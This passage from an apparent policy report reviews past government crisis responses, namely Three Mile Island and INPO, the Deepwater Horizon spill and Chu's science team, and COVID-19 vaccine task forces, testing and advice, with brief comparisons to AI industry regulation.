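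In *Three Mile Island*, J. Samuel Walker, the NRC's historian, calls the accident "the single most important event" in the regulation of American nuclear power. Emergency planning rules followed in 1980. A plant now needs a workable plan for the area within about ten miles, where people might have to shelter or leave, and another for protecting food and water within about 50 miles. Its operator must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. Operators and local governments must rehearse their plans together every two years, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency reviews the local part. The NRC also required better training and control rooms, an engineer available to advise each shift, and instruments that warn when the core is losing water.

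### An industry that inspects itself

The utilities began to act before the Kemeny report was published. They had realised that another accident at any plant could close every plant, and in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. INPO is a self-regulatory organisation that sets and enforces rules for its members, which include every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watches people work and grades the plant. INPO also accredits training programmes and circulates incident reports, so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse reaches everyone who needs it.

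INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. It shares its plant grades with the industry's chief executives, who see how their own plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. INPO keeps its detailed reports confidential, which encourages staff to be frank but leaves the public unable to judge INPO's work.

INPO relied heavily on the NRC, as its experience with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows. For years INPO criticised the plant's managers, who did little in response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent a damning assessment to the board of the company that ran the plant, and its top executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in the 1990s, described the NRC as the "gorilla in the closet" that made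 peer pressure work. INPO also benefited from conditions that AI companies proposing to regulate themselves may lack: its members seldom competed for customers, used similar equipment and could all be put out of business by an accident at one of them.

### Whether reactors became safer, and at what cost

Reactors have become much more reliable since 1979. The average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, reactors' electricity output rose from less than 60% of the theoretical maximum to about 90%. Serious incidents also became rarer.

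No American power reactor has melted down since then, in more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation, compared with one in about 500 reactor-years before the reforms. At the earlier rate, eight or more meltdowns would have been expected. But one accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and other things changed too. Operators gained experience, builders finished few new reactors after about 1990, and electricity deregulation gave owners a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns. The NRC and INPO probably deserve a good part of the credit, but nobody knows how much.

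The new system also missed a serious danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the site of the 1977 incident, found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had inspectors at the site, and INPO had been evaluating the plant for two decades. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection of the lid by several weeks.

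The main objection to the reforms is that they made nuclear power too expensive. In a 2016 study of construction costs, Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that reactors completed after the accident typically cost nearly three times as much as earlier ones and took about twice as long to build. Builders had to change half-finished plants to meet new requirements while paying very high interest rates. The emergency planning rules also gave local governments a powerful way to obstruct plants. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion but never entered commercial service, largely because the county and the state refused to join an evacuation plan.

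This decline began before the accident. Costs had been rising steeply since the late 1960s, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the accident. The reforms made the situation worse, but telephone lines, resident inspectors and shared incident reports, which addressed the failures of March 1979 most directly, account for very little of the cost of a reactor.

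### The five questions

Information was the weakest point of the response, as it often was for NEST. The owner's staff did not understand the state of the core, and the owner did not deliberately hide it. A legal right to their data would therefore not have been enough without better instruments and people able to interpret the readings.

The NRC knew a lot about reactor design but less about operator behavior and the chemistry of cooling water. Its authority was formally strong but confused in practice until President Carter intervened. After that, one person could speak about the reactor while the elected governor decided whether people should leave their homes.

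Some tools arrived quickly because other agencies already owned them. An Energy Department team, now part of NEST, had a helicopter measuring radiation over the plant on the first afternoon. Potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, was much harder to get. The government had no stockpile, so officials called a manufacturer early on Saturday. The first 11,000 bottles reached Harrisburg about a day later, and nearly a quarter of a million had arrived by the following Wednesday. Nobody needed them, but they would have arrived too late if there had been a large release on Friday.

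Denton's assignment ended within weeks, but the regulator kept his knowledge because he returned to his job as head of reactor licensing. He spent much of the next several years putting the reforms into effect.

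## The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010

On the evening of 20 April 2010 the Macondo oil well, about 50 miles from the Mississippi Delta, blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 people. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico until 15 July. BP operated the well, and a contractor, Transocean, owned the rig. The regulator at Three Mile Island had at least known the reactor's design, but the government knew so little about controlling a deep-water well that it sent a team of scientists under the energy secretary, Steven Chu, to learn the subject at BP's offices during the spill.

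### Why the government could not close the well

The top of the well was 5,000 feet below the surface, too deep for divers, so engineers had to use remotely operated vehicles. A blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of valves and steel rams, stood above the well. One ram should have cut through the drill pipe and sealed the well, but it did not close fully. The National Oil Spill Commission's *Stopping the Spill*, a November 2010 draft by the presidential inquiry's staff, describes only one other proven remedy, a relief well. Such a well meets the damaged one deep underground so that engineers can plug it from below. BP expected to need about 100 days to drill one.

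The government had no equipment of its own for this work. BP had ships, contractors and almost unlimited money, but it did not fully understand the blowout preventer either. Transocean had changed the device's plumbing without properly recording it. For nearly ten days, engineers tried to close one ram through a panel that operated a different ram, one that could not stop the flow.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, was the only agency responsible for understanding deep-water wells. It regulated oil companies' safety, but it also leased them the seabed and collected their royalties, which gave it a financial interest in more drilling. Many of its technical rules adopted standards written by the industry's trade association. One employee thought the industry had ten times the agency's expertise. MMS struggled to match oil companies' salaries, as governments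 now struggle to match those of AI companies.

At most five MMS employees in Houston oversaw BP's efforts to stop the leak. One worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. The employees checked that BP's procedures were safe and followed the rules, but did not judge whether a plan was likely to work or suggest a better one. When senior Interior officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

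### Chu's team

On 10 May, after BP's first attempt to contain the leak had failed, President Obama told Chu to form a team. Chu had won a Nobel Prize in physics and run a national laboratory. He called several scientists the next day, and they met BP in Houston at 6:30 the following morning.

Chu's deputy was Tom Hunter, who had worked mainly on nuclear weapons and was about to retire as director of Sandia National Laboratories. Richard Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb and had worked on putting out Kuwait's oil-well fires in 1991. Alexander Slocum, an engineer at MIT, had done some work on drilling design, and George Cooper had led the petroleum engineering programme at Berkeley. Arun Majumdar ran the Energy Department's agency for advanced research. After the first meeting, most of them took part by telephone. Engineers from Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore, the weapons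 laboratories that also supply people to NEST, stayed at BP's headquarters. Marcia McNutt, the director of the US Geological Survey (USGS), was already there.

The team had no formal place in the chain of command. Federal law required BP to stop the spill under the Coast Guard's direction and to pay for the work. BP drafted each procedure, MMS and Coast Guard officials reviewed it, and a Coast Guard admiral gave final approval. Chu had the president's backing, but he could not simply replace this process with his own orders.

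The advisers spent much of May learning about deep-water wells. MMS and the Coast Guard worked on the third floor of BP's building and the laboratory engineers on the eighteenth. One MMS employee was there for over two months without ever dealing with the engineers. BP answered the scientists' questions but did not volunteer data, so the scientists had to know what to ask for.

The scientists' role changed after another failed attempt to stop the well in late May. BP was reviewing the failure in a closed meeting when Lars Herbst, the MMS regional director, and Admiral Kevin Cook of the Coast Guard walked in and said they had a right to be there. BP's staff were surprised, because officials had apparently never insisted before. From then on, BP presented its plans to the scientists, who made it prepare for worst cases. On 19 June the Coast Guard formally required BP to submit every pending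 containment decision for review. In July Admiral Thad Allen, who led the national response, began to approve each major step personally. The Coast Guard had held this power since April but had lacked the technical judgment to use it well.

### How much oil was flowing

On 22 April the Coast Guard told reporters that the rig was leaking 8,000 barrels a day. The next day an admiral said no oil was coming from the well. BP's vehicles then found two leaks in the riser, the long pipe that had connected the well to the rig. The National Oil Spill Commission's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil* traces the official estimates that followed.

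| Date in 2010 | Barrels a day | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Unknown; the figure apparently came from BP |
| 28 April | 5,000 | One scientist's visual judgment of how fast oil was leaving the riser |
| 27 May | 12,000–19,000, or up to 25,000 by one method | Aerial images of the slick, video of the leaks and the amount of oil BP had collected |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000, most likely 25,000–30,000 | Pooled estimates from experts who had studied the video |
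| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | Video, sonar, oil collected and pressure readings at the leak |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 | Accurate pressure readings and a model of the reservoir |

The figure of 5,000 barrels a day came from a one-page note by a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). He calculated it by assuming that fluid was leaving a hole 40 centimetres wide at 15 centimetres a second, and that half of it was oil. But he thought the speed could be anything from 7 to 30 centimetres a second, and he left out the second leak. He called the estimate very rough and meant it as a warning that 1,000 barrels a day was far too low, yet it remained the official figure for a month.

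Outside scientists soon produced better estimates of the flow. On 12 May BP released 30 seconds of video of one leak, and within a day Steven Wereley, an engineer at Purdue University, had used software to track billows in the plume from frame to frame. After BP released video of the second leak, Wereley estimated that about 50,000 barrels of oil a day were escaping.

The government put Wereley on a new Flow Rate Technical Group led by McNutt, but the group's first estimate was still much too low. The Department of the Interior's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing* (2010) described the video team's range of 12,000 to 25,000 barrels a day as a lower bound. The range consisted of different experts' minimum estimates. Several of their maximum estimates exceeded 50,000, but the group did not publish them. Another team had measured oil on the surface from a NASA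 aircraft, a method that tends to miss oil that stays in deep water.

A better measurement might have been possible weeks earlier. On 1 May BP asked the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution to examine the blowout preventer and measure the flow, but cancelled the work to concentrate on a containment dome. Woods Hole took measurements on 31 May, using sonar to find the plume's size and sound waves to find its speed. Its refined result was 59,200 barrels a day. The Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011) names this method as the most accurate of those tried, although video gave answers sooner.

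The government's final estimate for the whole spill was 4.9 million barrels, give or take 10%. In 2015 a federal judge deciding BP's penalty settled on 4 million, between the government's figure and BP's.

Officials also had higher figures that they did not clearly explain to the public. By early May BP had given them a worst case of 60,000 barrels a day, and commission staff heard that the White House budget office had stopped NOAA from publishing its own worst-case projections. According to Winerman's *Report federal government underestimated underreported oil spill size*, officials replied that Admiral Allen and the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, had publicly mentioned more than 100,000 barrels in early May.

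### What the low estimates affected

The officials who managed the response said they had prepared for the worst case regardless of the official estimate. This may well be true of the clean-up at the surface, but the low estimates seem to have harmed the work at the well.

On 7 May BP tried to place a 98-ton steel dome over the larger leak and pipe the oil to a ship. Methane mixed with cold seawater and formed an icy slush that blocked the dome and made it float. Government officials later thought the heavy flow had made the slush form faster. Even without the slush, the dome could not have captured the 85% of the oil that BP had predicted, because the ship could process only 15,000 barrels a day.

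The next attempt, the "top kill", began on 26 May. BP pumped heavy drilling mud into the blowout preventer to try to force the oil back down. BP's modelling had suggested that this would probably fail if more than 15,000 barrels a day were flowing, while the national laboratories had based their calculations on 5,000. On the first day, a BP engineer told a senior official that the limit was about 13,000. The official replied that a forthcoming estimate would put the lower bound of the flow at 12,000 to 25,000. BP continued anyway, pumping mud at up to 80 barrels a minute over three days and adding golf balls and pieces of tyre rubber to block the gaps, but the oil kept flowing.

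BP thought the mud had most likely escaped through burst pressure-relief disks in one of the well's outer pipes. If the disks had burst, closing the top of the well could force oil sideways into the rock and up through the seabed, where it would be nearly impossible to contain. BP had been considering placing a second blowout preventer on top of the first, but BP and the government now put aside any plan to close the well. Several government scientists later concluded that the strong flow of oil had probably pushed the mud back out. The low estimates of the flow may therefore have delayed the closure by weeks, though BP would still have needed time to prepare the equipment.

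### The July pressure test

In mid-June BP began serious planning for a capping stack, a smaller blowout preventer that would fit tightly on top of the old one. A Well Integrity Team, mainly from the USGS and the national laboratories, studied whether closing the stack would be safe. Hickman, Hsieh and colleagues (2012), in *Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo Well*, describe the plan they agreed with BP. Once closed, the well should hold its pressure unless it was damaged.

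The team calculated that oil would reach the seabed after about 100,000 barrels had leaked into the rock, and the government set a limit of 20,000 to be safe. If the pressure during the test levelled off below 6,000 pounds per square inch (psi), the well was clearly leaking and BP had to reopen it within six hours. If it rose above 7,500 psi, the well was probably sound and the test could last 48 hours. A pressure between the two could mean either a slow leak or a reservoir that had lost more oil than expected. In that case, the test could run for 24 hours while scientists tried to find out which.

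About two hours before the test was due to start on 13 July, Exxon and Shell warned of new risks, and Allen postponed it for a day. Repairing a leak in the cap took another day. BP closed the well on the afternoon of 15 July. The pressure rose to about 6,600 psi but showed little sign of ever reaching 7,500. Peter Flemings, a University of Texas geoscientist who worked with the team, recalled thinking "now what do we do?" (Jackson School of Geosciences' *Uncharted Waters*).

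One team member's model implied that about 3,500 barrels a day were leaking into the rock. After an hour and a half, Chu's advisers agreed that BP should reopen the well. Garwin, who had opposed the test from the start, wondered whether it was already too late. Apparently nobody at the meeting argued for keeping the well shut, but BP wanted to do so and won the support of Herbst, who had not attended. Admiral Cook then reminded the decision-makers that they had already agreed to allow 24 hours for a reading like this. Even at 3,500 barrels a day, the leak would have taken more than five days to reach the government's limit.

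Steve Hickman of the USGS had photographed the pressure graph in Houston with his phone and sent it to his colleague Paul Hsieh in California. BP had warned that the results were "market sensitive" and should go only to people who strictly needed them. Hsieh worked through the night with MODFLOW, a USGS groundwater simulation program that can also model oil moving through porous rock.

Hsieh treated the reservoir as a square block with sealed sides and the well in the middle. BP had supplied estimates of its volume, about 110 million barrels, and of how easily oil moved through the rock. He had the model release 55,000 barrels a day for 86 days, or about 4.7 million barrels. He then reduced the flow to zero in six equal steps, to imitate how BP gradually closed the valve, and assumed that nothing leaked. The simulated pressure levelled off close to the measured 6,600 psi.

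Hsieh's model showed that an intact well and a depleted reservoir could explain the low pressure reading, although it did not rule out a leak. The expected 7,500 psi was too high because engineers had misjudged the reservoir's shape and relied on a poor gauge. Hsieh's result also depended on the improved flow estimate. With the old figure of 5,000 barrels a day, he would have subtracted less than half a million barrels from the reservoir and predicted a much higher pressure.

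BP and Hsieh presented their separate analyses the next morning, and participants disagree about which was more persuasive. The government kept the well shut and at first reviewed the decision every six hours. Ships used sonar to check for gas rising from the seabed, and repeated seismic surveys checked for oil collecting in the rock. By the eleventh day these surveys had ruled out any leak larger than about 1,300 barrels a day at the point that worried the team most. Hsieh changed the reservoir in his model from a square to a long, narrow channel, and the model continued to match the readings until 3 August, when BP began pumping in mud again. This time the mud worked because the oil was no longer moving. BP added cement and finished the relief well, and Allen declared the well dead on 19 September.

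### Whether the team helped

Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, told commission staff that the scientists had slowed the work and that theoretical scientists think about risk differently from engineers. Some of the laboratory engineers in Houston partly agreed. They valued the advisers' criticism of BP's plans, but they spent a lot of time proving that some of the advisers' own ideas would not work.

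One disputed idea was to put a pressure gauge in the "top hat", a loose cap that collected some of the oil in June. In their paper on the flow estimates, commission staff credited its readings with the first accurate upper estimate, 60,000 barrels a day. In their paper on stopping the spill, however, they suggested that the gauge was probably faulty and occupied a scarce underwater vehicle. The estimate was about right, perhaps partly by luck.

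A more serious charge is that Chu prolonged the spill by ending the top kill. *Macondo still matters to be resolved* (Bud's Offshore Energy, 2021) argues that the attempt failed because the mud was too light and BP pumped it too slowly. It draws on *Analysis of Well Containment and Control Attempts* (Tyagi, Smith and Bourgoyne, 2011), a study by Louisiana State University engineers for the commission's staff. Another Bud's Offshore Energy post claims that Chu stopped the operation over BP engineers' objections and that continuing would probably have ended the spill 48 days earlier.

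That would be a very serious mistake, but the evidence for it is weak. BP executives and members of Chu's team both told commission staff that they had agreed to stop after the third attempt. The post also relies on the well having turned out to be sound, which nobody knew in May, when BP itself was warning of burst disks.

The team's contribution was clearer from June onwards. The government pressed BP to fit the capping stack with two gauges accurate to within 2 psi, while the old blowout preventer's only gauge could be off by 400 psi. Hsieh's model would have been much less useful without the new gauges. On his first day in Houston, Garwin suggested drawing oil through pipes on the side of the blowout preventer, which removed up to 10,000 barrels a day from mid-June. The team therefore probably improved the response overall, even though its most eminent members nearly persuaded the government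 to reopen a sound well. The plan they had agreed before the test gave Hsieh, a permanent government scientist, time to show that they might be wrong.

### What became permanent

The Interior Department abolished the Minerals Management Service and by October 2011 had divided its work among three offices, for leasing, safety and revenue. The National Oil Spill Commission's *Deep Water* had called for a more independent safety agency and for an industry safety institute modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The oil industry set up a safety centre but placed it inside its trade association, which also lobbies for the industry.

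New rules required companies to show, before drilling, that they could obtain equipment to contain a deep-water blowout. Four major oil companies founded the Marine Well Containment Company, which keeps capping stacks ready for use. In a 2012 government drill, it lowered one to the seabed in almost 7,000 feet of water. Having capping stacks ready is probably the most valuable change, because BP had needed almost three months to design, build and install its cap. Stricter rules for blowout preventers followed in 2016. The first Trump administration relaxed some of them in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some in 2023.

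The reorganisation ended in July 2026, when the department merged the leasing and safety bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. Critics said this reversed a central reform made after the spill (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*), and senior lawmakers had already asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The merged agency's acting head, Matt Giacona, then left for Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*).

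In August the department also proposed looser rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, its second attempt under President Trump (Anchondo 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The department said it would maintain "strong safety and environmental oversight" (Oil and Gas Online, *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*). But in *Offshore Oil and Gas*, a report dated November 2026, Congress's auditor, the GAO, urged the department to do more to prepare for spills. The merger is too recent for accident figures to show whether it has made drilling more dangerous.

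### The five questions

The government depended on BP for most of its information, but BP itself lacked a reliable pressure gauge and an accurate record of its own blowout preventer. Better access to BP's information would have helped less than better instruments and an early measurement of the flow. The team had plenty of scientific talent but little experience of deep-water wells, and it needed several weeks to become useful.

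Authority was less of a problem than it first appeared, because the Coast Guard could already approve or reject BP's plans. But BP and its contractors owned nearly all the heavy equipment, so the government could not have carried out an operation alone. Its most useful tools were ones its agencies already had for other purposes, such as NOAA's sonar ships and the groundwater program.

Chu's advisers went back to their jobs, and no standing team remained. They and their colleagues left behind tested methods for measuring a deep-water leak, and that autumn McNutt said the government could now estimate the size of one quickly. Hickman and colleagues recorded the working arrangements a future team would need, including government scientists at the company's headquarters, a clear procedure for requesting data and full access to the company's analyses.

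## COVID-19: vaccine task forces, testing and scientific advice

COVID-19 reached the United States and Britain in January 2020, and both governments set up temporary teams to respond. Two of them, Operation Warp Speed and the UK Vaccine Taskforce, helped companies deliver effective vaccines before the end of the year. Other teams in the same governments did much worse at testing, contact tracing and buying protective equipment. Because these teams worked at the same time as the vaccine teams, and often for the same ministers, they can be compared more closely than teams that responded to accidents decades apart. But some of these jobs were harder than others, and permanent agencies made several of the worst mistakes.

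Much of the British evidence comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by Heather Hallett, a retired judge. It can compel witnesses to testify, as the Kemeny Commission could after Three Mile Island, and had published seven reports by November 2026.

### How the vaccine programmes worked

Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* puts the usual time to develop and approve a vaccine at 10 to 20 years. A company normally finishes one stage before paying for the next, to avoid building a factory for a vaccine that fails in trials. The task forces paid companies to overlap the stages. Manufacturers set up production lines and made doses while trials were still running, and the doses would have been worthless if the vaccine had failed. The final trials still had tens of thousands of participants, but taxpayers now carried much of the financial risk.

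Governments also signed advance purchase agreements, promising to buy a certain number of doses if a regulator approved the vaccine. Small companies often wanted part of the money up front, as well as help with manufacturing and trials. Large companies could mostly fund themselves and wanted a guaranteed customer.

Nobody knew which vaccine would work, so each team backed several. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invests in biotechnology, chaired the British taskforce from May to December 2020. Bingham (2025) recalls in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* that expert advisers gave a vaccine already in human trials about a 15% chance of success. If seven such vaccines succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.85⁷, or about 68%. The true figure was lower because most of the leading candidates trained the immune system to attack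 the same part of the virus, its spike protein, and might all have failed if that was the wrong target. Both teams spread their money over different vaccine technologies, which gave some protection against manufacturing problems and side effects but little against this shared risk.

### Operation Warp Speed

President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. It was a joint effort of the health and defence departments, and its goal was 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, who had run the vaccine business of the drug company GSK, led the scientific side. General Gustave Perna, one of the Army's most senior logistics officers, ran operations. Both had direct access to the two departments' secretaries and to the White House. The budget grew from about $10 billion to about $18 billion by the autumn.

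The operation backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies:

| Company | Technology | Main agreements in 2020 | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, plus about $955 million for development | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1 billion for 100 million doses | February 2021 |
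| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion for 300 million doses | Never |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion for 100 million doses | July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion for 100 million doses | Never |

An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells temporary instructions for making the spike protein. A viral vector vaccine delivers similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the protein itself. Pfizer took no American government money for development, and the government would pay only for doses delivered after authorisation, so Warp Speed deserves less credit for that vaccine than for Moderna's.

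In February 2021 the GAO described how much the operation had relied on the defence department. Officials had used the 1950 Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers priority for supplies under 18 contracts. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and 16 defence staff filled in as quality controllers at two plants that had not yet hired enough people.

Even so, the operation missed its early delivery targets. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 2.8 million had received a first dose by then. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the number due by the end of March. The operation delivered vaccine to the states well, but state health departments had to give the injections, and Congress did not approve most of their funding for this until late December.

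### The UK Vaccine Taskforce

Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, wanted a team that worked only on vaccines. DSIT's *Opening Statement on Behalf of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) explains that the health department could not handle both this work and the immediate emergency. The government launched the taskforce on 17 April 2020 and housed it in the business department. Its first staff were civil servants who knew little about the pharmaceutical industry and had asked a management consultancy to survey the world's vaccines. When Bingham arrived in May, she decided that the consultants did not know enough either and gave the work to industry experts under her deputy, Clive Dix, who had run two biotechnology companies.

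Bingham had accepted the unpaid post on condition that she report directly to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, have a dedicated budget and serve for only six months. She saw little of Johnson after that, but his support was well known. Her steering group of 11 combined people from industry with officials who knew how Whitehall worked. Nick Elliott, a former army officer from the defence ministry, led the civil service side. More than 150 people were working for the taskforce by the end of the year.

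Dix's team narrowed about 190 candidates to a shortlist. For each proposed deal, officials wrote a business case, often more than 100 pages long, on a standard template that had no section for science. Four ministers, sitting as an investment panel, then approved or rejected the deal at short notice. The outside experts could recommend a vaccine but needed ministers to commit public money.

In June 2020 the team estimated that it would need about £5 billion by the end of 2022. Bingham admits that this was largely guesswork, and officials estimated the benefit to the economy at between £10 billion and £200 billion. In December Parliament's auditor, the National Audit Office (NAO), reported that the taskforce had contracts for up to 267 million doses of five vaccines, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, and provisional agreements for two more vaccines. Including distribution in England, the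 government expected to spend up to £11.7 billion.

Bingham told the NAO that its review was "poorly conceived" and had distracted her team at a crucial time. The auditors had planned it before the taskforce signed any vaccine contracts, so her irritation is understandable. But the taskforce was committing billions to products that might not work, and Parliament needed to know this before the money was spent.

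Britain at first wanted to protect about 30 million people, so it was a small customer compared with the United States or the European Union. It competed by making trials easier to run, for example with a national register of volunteers. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, reviewed trial data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application, and approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December. The first patient received it six days later. Hallett cites a study estimating that vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. The NAO's review of the programme in England found that about 4% of doses had gone to waste, far less than planners had expected.

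Temporary teams for medicines had a more mixed record. At the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's closing hearing on vaccines and medicines (2025), a lawyer argued that the medicines programme had been slower and more bureaucratic, and had left behind people whose immune systems could not respond to a vaccine. Its biggest success was the RECOVERY trial, which university researchers ran in NHS hospitals. The trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, prevented deaths in severely ill patients, and by March 2021 the drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain. RECOVERY could start quickly because the NHS already had research staff in its hospitals.

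### What the vaccine teams inherited

Moderna's vaccine entered human trials on 16 March 2020, two months before Operation Warp Speed began. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed how to alter mRNA so that it did not set off a harmful immune reaction. After MERS, another coronavirus disease, broke out in 2012, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health and several universities learned to hold the spike protein in the shape most useful for a vaccine. The institutes were already working with Moderna when Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, and the institutes and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days.

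Warp Speed also inherited staff who could write the contracts from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress had created in 2006 to pay companies for vaccines and drugs that had no ordinary market. BARDA was already funding Moderna and Johnson & Johnson before the operation began. In Britain, Oxford University scientists adapted a MERS vaccine they had been developing with government money.

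Hallett's reasons for Britain's success list decades of research and the country's clinical research infrastructure first, and also include the temporary taskforces. Starmer (2026), then prime minister, similarly credited the life sciences industry and public health services that could vaccinate a whole population. The vaccine teams thus resembled NEST, in that most of the knowledge they needed already existed in permanent institutions. The teams added money and quick decisions, which probably saved months.

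### The faulty American test kits

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the permanent American public health agency, began sending test kits to state laboratories in early February 2020. The test looked for three short stretches of the virus's genetic material, copying each until there was enough to detect. Many laboratories found that the kit gave a positive signal for the third stretch even in a sample with no virus. CDC scientists later found that synthetic viral material had contaminated one component of the kit, and that two ingredients of another could stick together and produce a false signal.

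Once the health secretary had declared an emergency, hospitals and universities could not use their own tests without authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration. The agency seldom enforced such a requirement in ordinary times. On 26 February it let states ignore the faulty third component, and three days later it relaxed the rule for hospitals, but by then the virus had been spreading undetected for weeks.

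After a large MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that companies could get emergency approval for new tests. It approved its first commercial COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020. The CDC had better scientists than most governments have, but the United States had allowed its early testing to depend on one laboratory. An outside team might have spotted the contamination sooner, but changing the rule, which only the regulator could do, mattered more.

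### The White House task force and the search for supplies

The White House Coronavirus Task Force, which Trump set up on 29 January 2020, had expert members, including the head of the CDC and Anthony Fauci, who had run the government's infectious disease institute since 1984, but its authority was less clear. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned reporters that disruption to everyday life might be severe. Share prices fell, Trump was furious, and the next day he put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the task force. Pence's office then took control of officials' public statements. President Carter had also insisted that one person speak for the federal government at Three Mile Island, but he chose an engineer, Denton, and let him speak freely. Trump, by contrast, often contradicted his experts at the briefings.

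In March Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser, brought in a group of volunteers, mostly young people from consulting and investment firms, to help find masks, gowns and ventilators. Few had experience with medical supplies or government purchasing. One of them complained to Congress that they had to use personal email accounts and prioritize tips from political allies and television presenters. The group also forwarded an offer of ventilators from an engineer in California. New York State paid him about $69 million, received no ventilators and had to demand a refund. The administration replied that volunteers only sorted through leads, while career officials decided what to buy.

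Britain had a similar problem on a larger scale. Officials set up a fast track, the "VIP lane", for offers of protective equipment that came through ministers, MPs and senior officials. The NAO found that about one in ten suppliers in this lane won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it. The High Court ruled in 2022 that the lane was unlawful, although it thought the two companies in the case would probably have won contracts anyway. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026) reports that Hallett called the lane "misguided", and The Irish Times' *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic* (2026) gives the inquiry's estimate of the waste. Ministers argued that they needed some way to sort thousands of offers while hospitals were running out of gowns. They did, but a referral from a minister was not evidence that a company could make them.

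### Scientific advice in Britain

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is a committee that the British government activates in a crisis. A small permanent secretariat supports it, but its members are mostly unpaid academics from whichever fields the emergency requires. SAGE first discussed the new virus on 22 January 2020, soon after British scientists began developing a test.

On 12 March the government stopped testing most people outside hospital. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a summary of the inquiry's November 2026 report on testing, says Britain had a reliable test in January but lacked the coordinated laboratory capacity to continue community testing. SAGE's scientists therefore had to estimate the size of the epidemic from hospital cases, which lag infections by a week or more. On 10 March they thought Britain was four or five weeks behind Italy, but the gap was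 probably about two weeks.

SAGE recommended much stricter measures on 16 March, and Johnson ordered a lockdown on 23 March. In its November 2025 report, the inquiry judged the response of all four UK governments "too little, too late", a phrase that NEN's *COVID verdict* uses as its headline. The inquiry estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. This figure comes from a model and is uncertain because many people had started to stay at home before the order.

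The report found that SAGE gave good advice at great speed but that ministers never told it clearly what they wanted to achieve. Two House of Commons committees had been harsher on the advisers in 2021. They thought that officials and advisers had shared a fatalistic belief that the spread could only be slowed, and had paid too little attention to the Asian countries that were stopping it. Both explanations seem right. Advisers can compare policies much more usefully once a minister has chosen a goal, and SAGE's early members included many influenza modellers but few people who had run a large testing and tracing programme.

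### NHS Test and Trace

On 7 May 2020 the government appointed Dido Harding to lead a new organisation, NHS Test and Trace. Harding was a Conservative member of the House of Lords who chaired NHS Improvement, which oversaw hospitals. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), she confirmed that she had worked in telecoms from 2010. NHS Test and Trace aimed to test anyone with symptoms, find the people they had met and ask them all to stay at home. Despite its name, it was part of the health department, and it relied heavily on private companies and consultants.

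NHS Test and Trace, England's testing and contact-tracing programme, expanded on a scale and at a speed that few countries matched. Its daily testing capacity rose from around 100,000 in May 2020 to more than 800,000 in January 2021, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. Researchers later estimated that its phone app, which warned people who had been near an infected user, prevented several hundred thousand infections in its first three months.

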